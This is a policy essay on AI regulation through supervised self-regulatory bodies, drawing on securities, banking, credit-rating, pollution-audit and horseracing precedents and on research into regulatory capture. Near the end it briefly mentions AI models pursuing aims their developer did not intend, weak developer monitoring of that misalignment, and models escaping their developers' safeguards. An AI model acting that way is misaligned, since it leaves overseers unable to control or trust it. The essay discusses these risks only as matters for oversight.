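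The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this campaign. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, won damages, but only after years in court. A legislature that adopts an outside AI standard should check how the standards body admits and counts its voters, because a large developer could easily send 230 employees to a meeting.

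### From the 1934 Act to FINRA

Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) also enforce the rules they write. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left stock exchanges to govern themselves in most matters. The Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chair, comparing the government's power to a loaded shotgun behind the door. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the system to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

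The rules the securities industry wrote for itself often favored the industry. The New York Stock Exchange made its members charge fixed minimum commissions, so investors could not shop for a cheaper broker. In the late 1960s many brokers failed because they could not process the growing volume of trades, and the exchanges had not made them prepare. The SEC abolished fixed commissions in May 1975. A month later Congress required SROs to get the SEC's approval for most rule changes, widened the SEC's review of their disciplinary decisions, and let the SEC add to or delete their rules.

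Stronger supervision did not prevent the next failure. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on Nasdaq, the NASD's own market, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its dealers and had given them too much influence over its regulatory work. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from the market and in 2007 combined with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

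Federal control over the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations grew mostly because their members had used self-regulation to protect their income. Congress took 41 years to give the SEC full power over these organizations' rules, but an AI statute could give a regulator the same power over private rule-writing bodies from the start.

Even with supervision, SRO rules take less time than ordinary agency rules. The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposed FINRA rule to approve it, reject it or open a longer review, and the whole process may not exceed 240 days. Some changes, including most fees, take effect when FINRA files them. Major agency rules take years, though this comparison overstates FINRA's speed because the SEC's time limits exclude the time FINRA spends drafting.

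### How much power a private body may hold

The courts also require supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that would have bound smaller coal producers to miners' wages and hours negotiated by their largest competitors and mine workers. Four years later the Court accepted a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that, under the rule that grew out of these cases, a private body may help to govern only if it is subordinate to an agency with authority over it.

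The agency does not have to supervise strictly. In the FCC subsidy case, *Consumers' Research*, the challengers complained that the FCC simply approved whatever its private administrator proposed. The Supreme Court answered that the FCC's approval was enough, however freely given, because nothing took effect without it.

#### The horseracing cases

Congress tested the limits of this rule in 2020, when it created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC supervises the Authority, but at first had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the policy.

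The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, copying a provision from securities law. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

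Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can reverse a penalty, but the penalty usually takes effect first. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld these powers against a general challenge, reasoning that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to make the Authority ask permission. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The losing parties in both cases and the federal government asked the Supreme Court to review the question, and their petitions were pending in September.

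The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not automatically threaten FINRA, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and withdraw its registration. The FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing body. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not use an expedited process to expel a member without SEC review. Expulsion would have closed the broker's business before the SEC could review the decision. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue.

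#### Who appoints the directors

Opponents also argue that the directors of such bodies hold government office and so must be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because it considers the Authority private. Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racing company, has asked the Supreme Court to decide the point, and Supreme Court Report listed its petition as pending in September. On 3 December, Berry (2026) sided with the company in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, arguing that Congress had given the Authority government power.

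A private AI body would have a strong legal position if it wrote standards that took effect only after an agency approved them, but a much weaker one if it could fine a developer or stop a release before any official had reviewed the case.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators tried a different way of using private expertise. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. A 1988 agreement of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, required $8 of capital for an ordinary $100 company loan, whether the borrower was sound or close to failure. Banks could therefore earn more on risky loans without holding more capital.

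The Basel II agreement of 2004 let a bank estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned those estimates into a capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each bank's model, but the bank knew its borrowers and its model better than they did, and lower estimates meant it needed less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks took advantage of this. Germany introduced the new rules in 2007, and the banks that chose to use models moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, so for several years a single bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard method. Many companies also borrowed from more than one bank. The researchers could therefore compare loans to the same company at the same time under the two methods, which removes most differences between borrowers.

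The study found that the default estimates banks used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money, yet they carried lower capital requirements. The most telling result is that banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which they would have had no reason to do if they believed their own low estimates. The understatement was larger at banks that stood to gain more from it. Large banks, which could afford to build models, also expanded their lending at the expense of small ones.

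The study covers one country during a financial crisis, when many models would have underestimated defaults. The comparison with loans to the same companies under the standard method accounts for much of this problem, but it cannot show what would have happened in calmer years.

Supervisors also found that banks disagreed with each other. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison of how 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Differences between their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark.

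Regulators responded by limiting the models. American regulators decided in 2011 that a large bank's own models could not lower its capital requirement below the standard one. The European Central Bank inspected models at 65 banks, found more than 5,000 deficiencies, and made corrections that raised the banks' measured risk by about 12%, or €275 billion. In 2017 the Basel Committee barred models for some kinds of lending and agreed that a bank's total measured risk under its own models should not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. The floor came 13 years after the models were introduced to make the rules more sensitive to risk, and it makes them somewhat less so.

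Frontier developers are in a similar position when they write their own safety policies, choose the tests and judge the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. A regulator could use these policies but add minimum requirements, such as outside testing of every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's own assessment concluded.

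### Assessors paid by the firms they assess

Hiring an outsider solves the problem only if they have no reason to please the firm. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s the largest agencies began charging the borrowers. From 1975 the SEC used ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, and other regulators followed, so a high rating became valuable to a borrower even if investors doubted it.

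Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and could approach several rating agencies before hiring the one that offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave that rating to about 30 every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

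These numbers do not prove that payment caused the error, since the agencies' models also failed to allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. Better evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 but Standard & Poor's did not until 1974, and John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after it switched. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit.

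In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new structured finance security. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC did not adopt the idea, so borrowers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The act also required regulators to remove credit ratings from their own rules.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers in India tested a reform close to the one that Congress dropped. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client.

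Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 factories in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system. For the others they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory had no control over the payment.
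- Technical staff returned to some factories without warning and measured the same pollutants again. These visits are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the back-checks.

The team also carried out back-checks under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but in the back-checks, 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not from better auditors.

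The factories' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system, and most of the drop came from the most polluting factories. These factories presumably expected the regulator to act once it had accurate reports, so an agency without the will or power to punish anyone could not count on the same reduction.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Randomly assigning auditors without back-checks might have produced independent auditors who did careless work. Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job than an AI verifier, since anyone with the right instrument can repeat a smoke measurement. Still, the experiment is the strongest evidence available on paid assessors, because chance determined which factories faced the new rules.

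### Proposals for a "FINRA for AI"

Most American proposals for AI have been modeled on FINRA. Mark Thomas, who researched AI governance at Harvard Law School, suggested a federally supervised self-regulatory organization in April 2026. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan in which independent experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the federal government would supervise.

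Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop another version, which would put the SEC in charge, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among the supporters. Some sceptics of financial self-regulation now support the idea too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) favours it on the grounds that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published an argument for abolishing FINRA.

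#### The developers' own body

The federal version stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to start without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says it is expected to set standards for testing and incident reports and to certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced what enforcement powers it would have.

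*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the White House plan lost momentum after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Meta and many developers of open models would not be part of the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to competitors, and the steel conduit vote is a reason to take that fear seriously.

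A voluntary body avoids the private nondelegation problem because it has no government power. But a developer could leave it whenever a standard became expensive, whereas FINRA's rules are binding because its members cannot resign and keep dealing with the public. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*, would accept SROs in a narrow role, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

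#### A supervised design

Thomas offers the most detailed design for a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO). Membership would be compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the supervising agency, not the SRO, would update that threshold. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. New governors would need majority support from each group. The supervisor could require a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write one itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without that threat the industry would write one set of rules and then no more.

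Thomas also wants the SRO to be able to pay engineers about $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom, but says it never has. That slightly overstates the case, because the OCC already funds itself from fees on banks and sets its own pay, although no federal agency pays its staff close to $1 million.

Thomas sees the board as a source of independence, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Berry's argument about appointments could undo this advantage. If courts decided that SRO governors were government officers, the president or an agency head would have to appoint them, and could probably dismiss them too.

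### Competing verifiers

Other proposals would replace the single industry body with several private ones. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that a government choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would use licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

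Competition among verifiers helps only if the customer wants an accurate answer. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, a smaller rating agency, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. A developer choosing among verifiers would have the same reason as a bond issuer to prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw licences from private regulators that fall short, but a government that could easily spot bad verification would have less need for private verifiers.

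*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would lose money when another had an accident, which would give it a reason to care about its competitors' safety. This could work well for moderate and fairly frequent losses, but it would work less well for a catastrophe larger than the insurer's funds, because owners who cannot pay for all the damage have less than the full incentive to prevent it.

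### Whether supervision removes the speed advantage

The Cato Institute makes the strongest objection to copying FINRA. Supporters want a private body because it can act faster than an agency, but the Constitution requires an agency to supervise it more closely as its power grows. Approvals, appeals and hearings then bring back the delays. Cato expects the government to gradually take control of any AI self-regulatory organization with wide powers, as the SEC did in securities.

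A paper by law professor Kevin Frazier examines whether a private AI regulator modeled on FINRA could survive a constitutional challenge. The abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), starts from the premise that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging whether developers have controlled them.

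The objection is convincing for penalties. An AI body that wanted to block a release would probably need an official's agreement first, as *Alpine* suggests, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would contest the decision. The objection is less convincing for technical standards. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a horseracing rule, and *Consumers' Research* allows an agency to approve a private proposal quickly and without much argument, so an AI body could still update its tests several times a year.

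#### Splitting the functions

Cato instead proposes a group of specialised private bodies, each attached to an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all evaluators. The private bodies would test and advise, while agencies would keep the power to impose penalties or stop a release.

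Separating advice from coercion is sensible, because it puts official approval where courts are most likely to require it. Dividing the work by subject is harder to justify for general-purpose models. One model can write malicious code and explain how to make a pathogen, so its developer would have to deal with several evaluators. No agency is obviously responsible for loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's safeguards. The supervisors might also be slow, since the cybersecurity agency in Cato's example missed its deadline for a rule on reporting cyberattacks.

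### Who should choose, pay and check an AI verifier

The evidence is clearest that a developer should not pick its own verifier, because both the Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies were lenient with the clients who hired them. CAISI or another public body could assign one at random from a licensed list. The list would be short at first, and the assigning body would need to exclude the qualified people who have worked for the developer or hope to, which would leave even fewer to draw from.

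Developers can still pay for the system as long as they cannot withhold the money from a particular verifier. Thomas would fund his SRO through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The formula for such a levy needs care because it can be challenged in court. The horseracing body charged racetracks partly according to prize money until Churchill Downs challenged a bill of about $2 million. A federal court found the formula arbitrary in April 2026. Congress could avoid some similar litigation by writing the basis of the levy into the statute.

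Drafters are probably most likely to leave out checks on the verifiers' work, because these look like paying for the same work twice. But a public agency need only repeat a small random sample of tests, provided that verifiers don't know which ones. It could also borrow the Basel Committee's method and give several verifiers the same models, including one in which it had planted a dangerous ability. Verifiers that missed it would lose pay or their licence.

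Repeated tests would catch dishonesty and carelessness, but not a mistake that every verifier shared, like the one the rating agencies made about house prices. An agency would need its own researchers to look for shared mistakes. ARI argues that the government should do the verification itself at first, since no independent market exists yet, and gradually hand it over to approved private bodies. That order makes sense, because an agency that has tested models itself will be better at judging whether others have tested them properly. This approach would require a larger CAISI. Some of the people planning the developers' standards body already doubt that the centre has the resources to test frontier models as they become more complex.

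## Regulatory capture and the evidence for it

A regulator that cannot test frontier models itself has to rely on what their developers tell it, and critics would soon call it captured. They might be right, but people say the same about almost every regulator, often because a rule happened to suit the industry. Proving capture takes much more evidence, and few studies of American agencies supply all of it.

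### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the accusation of regulatory capture its best-known theoretical basis in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, since a government can keep out new competitors, fix prices or pay subsidies. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from such favours, so they organise to get them, while millions of consumers each lose too little for most of them to organise in opposition. Politicians supply the regulation in return for votes and money. Stigler's examples included state limits on the weight of trucks, which helped the railways, and occupational licences, which kept newcomers out.

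Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find. Every regulation leaves some people better off than others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. A safety standard that an agency adopts for good reasons may still help large firms, because they can afford to meet it.

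Carpenter and Moss define capture as an industry's deliberate steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, and the steering must be consistent or repeated. The definition covers the writing of a statute as well as its enforcement. Someone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove it wrong.
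2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most claims of capture fail on the third point. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares until Congress began deregulating them in 1978. Even in that case, they find the evidence of the industry's role incomplete. They accept that their test may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are more common and do more harm, because people who call an agency captured often demand its abolition.

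Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new system. Under "weak" capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler's theory was mainly about firms that wanted more regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss point out that this fits modern health, safety and environmental rules poorly, since many of these cover a wide range of industries.

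Carpenter, writing in the online publication ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well if a statute requires, say, a particular cut in pollution, but it gives much less guidance if the statute only tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks.

### Influence, expertise and agreement

Suppose an AI agency proposes that developers run an expensive test before releasing a model, then drops the test from the final rule after developers object. Developers may have shown that the test gave meaningless results, in which case dropping it improved the rule. The agency's own scientists may have doubted the test all along. Or the agency may have given up a useful test because developers threatened to sue, or because the official in charge hoped to work for one of them. Only the last two explanations suggest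 capture, and a single concession would not be enough to establish it, because the definition requires a repeated shift.

To choose between the explanations, a researcher would need to know what the agency's staff thought before the developers objected, whether scientists with no stake in the industry shared the objection, and whether the agency had made similar concessions elsewhere.

### Three routes to capture

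The most familiar route to capture is for firms to donate to an official's political allies, offer the official a later job or threaten a lawsuit. Much of this activity leaves little trace in lobbying records. Harvard (2024) describes research by Carpenter and Brian Libgober on 905 meetings with members of the Federal Reserve Board between 2010 and 2018. They identified 6,155 people who met the board about the Dodd-Frank Act, of whom only 953 had registered as lobbyists. The registration rules do not cover many people who press a client's case at an agency, including many lawyers.

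A second route to capture is a shared outlook. Officials who spend years with an industry may come to see its problems as the industry does, without anyone offering them anything. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Carpenter and Moss note that Olney's letter, which later writers often quoted as proof of capture, is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter. They hold this "cultural" capture to the same test as any other kind, so a researcher would have to show that firms set out to change how officials thought.

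The third route is dependence on the industry's information. In one form of this, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls "information capture," firms submit so much technical material that groups with fewer staff cannot keep up. An EPA official told Cary Coglianese in an interview that without industry's help the agency would write "ridiculous" rules because it did not fully understand what it was regulating. A corporate official told him of spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and submitting it before the agency had really begun its own work.

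Ordinary procedure adds to the advantage. Judges may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so agency staff try to settle the main points before publishing the proposal, when the Administrative Procedure Act does not require them to record whom they talk to. After that, a group that does not raise its objections in detailed comments usually loses the right to raise them in court.

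### Officials who move to industry

The case of Meredith Attwell Baker shows how hard it is to prove that a job offer influenced a decision. In January 2011 Baker, an FCC commissioner, voted to approve the cable company Comcast's takeover of NBC Universal. Four months later she announced that she was leaving to work for Comcast. The timing looked bad, but three other commissioners also voted for the takeover, so it would have gone through without her vote.

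Larger studies test whether officials who want jobs in industry go easy on possible employers or try to impress them by being tough and skilful regulators. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms had achieved tougher results, which supports the second idea. The researchers also found some signs of leniency in narrower groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

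David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This pattern fits banks hiring people who understood strict rules better than it fits banks rewarding leniency. It does not rule out individual regulators trading leniency for jobs. Hiring for expertise also gives regulators a different bad incentive, to favour complicated rules that make their knowledge valuable.

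The clearest evidence for capture comes from patent examiners. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. Each examiner decides alone on many similar applications, so researchers can compare how the same examiner treats different firms. Such comparisons are harder in rulemaking, where many people work on a single rule.

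At an AI agency, staff incentives would depend largely on the job. Someone who reviewed individual models for release would be in a position like the patent examiner's, while someone who brought cases in public courts would have more reason to look tough.

### Who comments and who gets changes

In a 2006 article in the *Journal of Politics*, Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew with businesses' share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little business advantage. Agencies moved in the direction businesses wanted, but the study does not show that the comments caused the move. Officials may have already planned the changes or found the businesses' arguments better.

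In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) followed each rule for much longer, using the 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution that Pierce cited for their long drafting periods. Before proposing a rule, the EPA had an average of 170 recorded contacts with industry, about half of them in response to its own requests for information. It had nine contacts with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. After the proposal, industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule. Public interest groups filed an average of 2.4 and commented on fewer than half the rules.

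The EPA made an average of 13 changes to each rule in response to significant comments, and 83% of the significant changes weakened the rule. The more comments industry filed, the more weakening changes the EPA made. The political party in power does not explain this, because the EPA was, if anything, more willing to weaken rules under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and they could not separate large changes from trivial ones. Their coders agreed poorly on some categories. An agency that expects pressure may also propose a stricter rule than it wants and then retreat to what it planned. The contact figures are stronger evidence, even though the EPA was not obliged to record early contacts. They show that industry was nearly the only outside group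 in contact with the EPA while it was writing its proposals, at an agency with a reputation for resisting the more obvious kinds of capture.

The study also qualifies the case for strict deadlines. The EPA issued 73% of these rules under court orders enforcing statutory deadlines, and environmental groups probably brought most or all of the lawsuits. The groups thus had a lot of influence over the timing of the rules but little over their content. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rushing may even have made the agency more dependent on the companies that had the data.

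#### Financial rules after 2010

*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec 2013) examines the early work on the Volcker rule, a part of the Dodd-Frank Act that limits banks' trading for their own profit. Regulators asked for comments before they wrote a proposal and received about 8,000 letters, 91% of which were versions of one form letter that advocacy groups had supplied. The other letters from individuals averaged 86 words and mostly expressed anger at the banks, while the longest industry letter ran to 19,500 words.

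The meeting logs were even more one-sided. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for about 93% of the contacts that five agencies recorded between July 2010 and the proposal in October 2011. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings. Krawiec measured only attempts at influence, so the figures cannot show whether the banks got what they wanted. It would be hard to make the same count for other laws, because the agencies published these logs voluntarily.

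*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) came closer to measuring results by examining how firms' share prices moved in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced Dodd-Frank rules. Both commenting and meeting with the Fed were associated with abnormal gains, worth tens of billions of dollars in total, with larger gains for meetings. Share prices are a better measure than counts of changes to the text because investors had strong reasons to judge the rules accurately. But firms may have asked for meetings on the rules where they already expected to do well, and a gain for shareholders does not prove a loss for the public.

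*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a 2024 draft by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, is the largest study so far. It covers 264,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules from seven agencies. It found that 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders. Within every type of organisation, the wealthier ones commented more. The study measured success by looking for ten-word phrases that appeared in a comment and in the final rule document but not in the proposal. Wealthier companies did better, largely because their comments contained more technical and legal detail. Campaign donations and spending on registered lobbying explained little of the difference.

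The phrase count has a weakness, because a final rule document includes the agency's discussion of the comments, where the agency may repeat a bank's words in order to reject them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other studies of SEC rules disagree about whether a commenter's resources matter. The Dodd-Frank study includes a caution about inferring cause, but its explanation is plausible. If that explanation is right, paying for experts to help poorer groups would do more for fair rulemaking than limiting campaign donations.

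Public campaigns may not offset business influence either. According to *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns in rulemaking, coalitions do better when they recruit more members of Congress, but members side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

### Evidence from AI policy

Tran and colleagues provide the best evidence on comments about AI. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from individual businesses. Businesses were not much more likely than others to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

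That conclusion is fair but narrow. A developer's most valuable information is probably its own test results and training records, which it can describe to officials without citing anything. The study did not measure influence or cover private meetings, which seem to have mattered more in finance. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may be leaving the detailed argument to them.

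Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried most that companies' influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Interviews like these are good for identifying methods to look for, but they cannot show how often the methods work. Some of what the experts described, such as advocacy, is also ordinary politics.

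#### Election spending

Companies and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. These donations show that donors tried to influence policy, but not that policy shifted. After the November 2026 elections, the newsletter *Transformer* judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well.

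The spending also shows that AI developers do not share a single interest that a regulator could serve. If AI resembles finance, campaign money will affect whether Congress creates an agency and what powers it gets more than how the agency writes its rules.

#### Rules that burden rivals

Stigler's theory predicts that leading developers will ask for regulation that smaller competitors cannot afford. A licence or a compulsory audit costs a large developer a tiny share of its revenue and might stop a start-up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge when he called a legislative plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Developers reply that such proposals would apply to them first. ARI notes that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal law, and California's frontier law puts its heaviest duties only on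 developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A company loses little by proposing a duty that it already performs, and a rule that binds everyone can hurt small firms more than large ones. Exemptions do not always protect them. The Dodd-Frank Act exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets from its limit on debit card fees, but small banks feared that the limit would become the market price. Their trade association asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for exempt banks, but it did not. Officials had met individually with several large banks but with no small banks.

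The evidence on AI so far better supports the theory that companies use capture to weaken rules than the theory that they use it to create barriers for rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of capture, observes that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new barriers. ARI wrote in mid-2026 that no law or proposal would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Companies trying to shut out rivals would probably ask for more expensive requirements. Lobbying over the EU's code of practice also included efforts to lighten its commitments.

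#### Evidence that developers withhold

Two reviews by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much outsiders depend on developers for information. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic had let METR see internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A month earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR thought the claim was probably right, but examples left out of the public version made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

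An official who had read only the redacted version would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. If an agency based a rule on that impression, Anthropic would have influenced the rule without lobbying anyone. These redactions are not themselves capture, because Anthropic chose to let an outsider look and gave a reason that may well be sound, and no agency changed a policy as a result.

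### Which procedures leave the most room

Most evidence of business advantage comes from studies of notice-and-comment rulemaking, partly because that procedure leaves the best records. Fewer studies cover guidance and enforcement, but that does not mean firms have less influence over them.

| Procedure | Best opening for the industry | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule | Talks before the proposal | Comments and the agency's reasons; early talks only if the agency records them |
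| Guidance | Drafting, and later requests for exceptions | Often only the finished document |
| Enforcement case | Settlement talks, and the decision whether to sue | The complaint and order, but usually nothing if there is no case |
| Supervised private body | Choosing the board and writing the first draft | Mainly what the body files with its supervisor |

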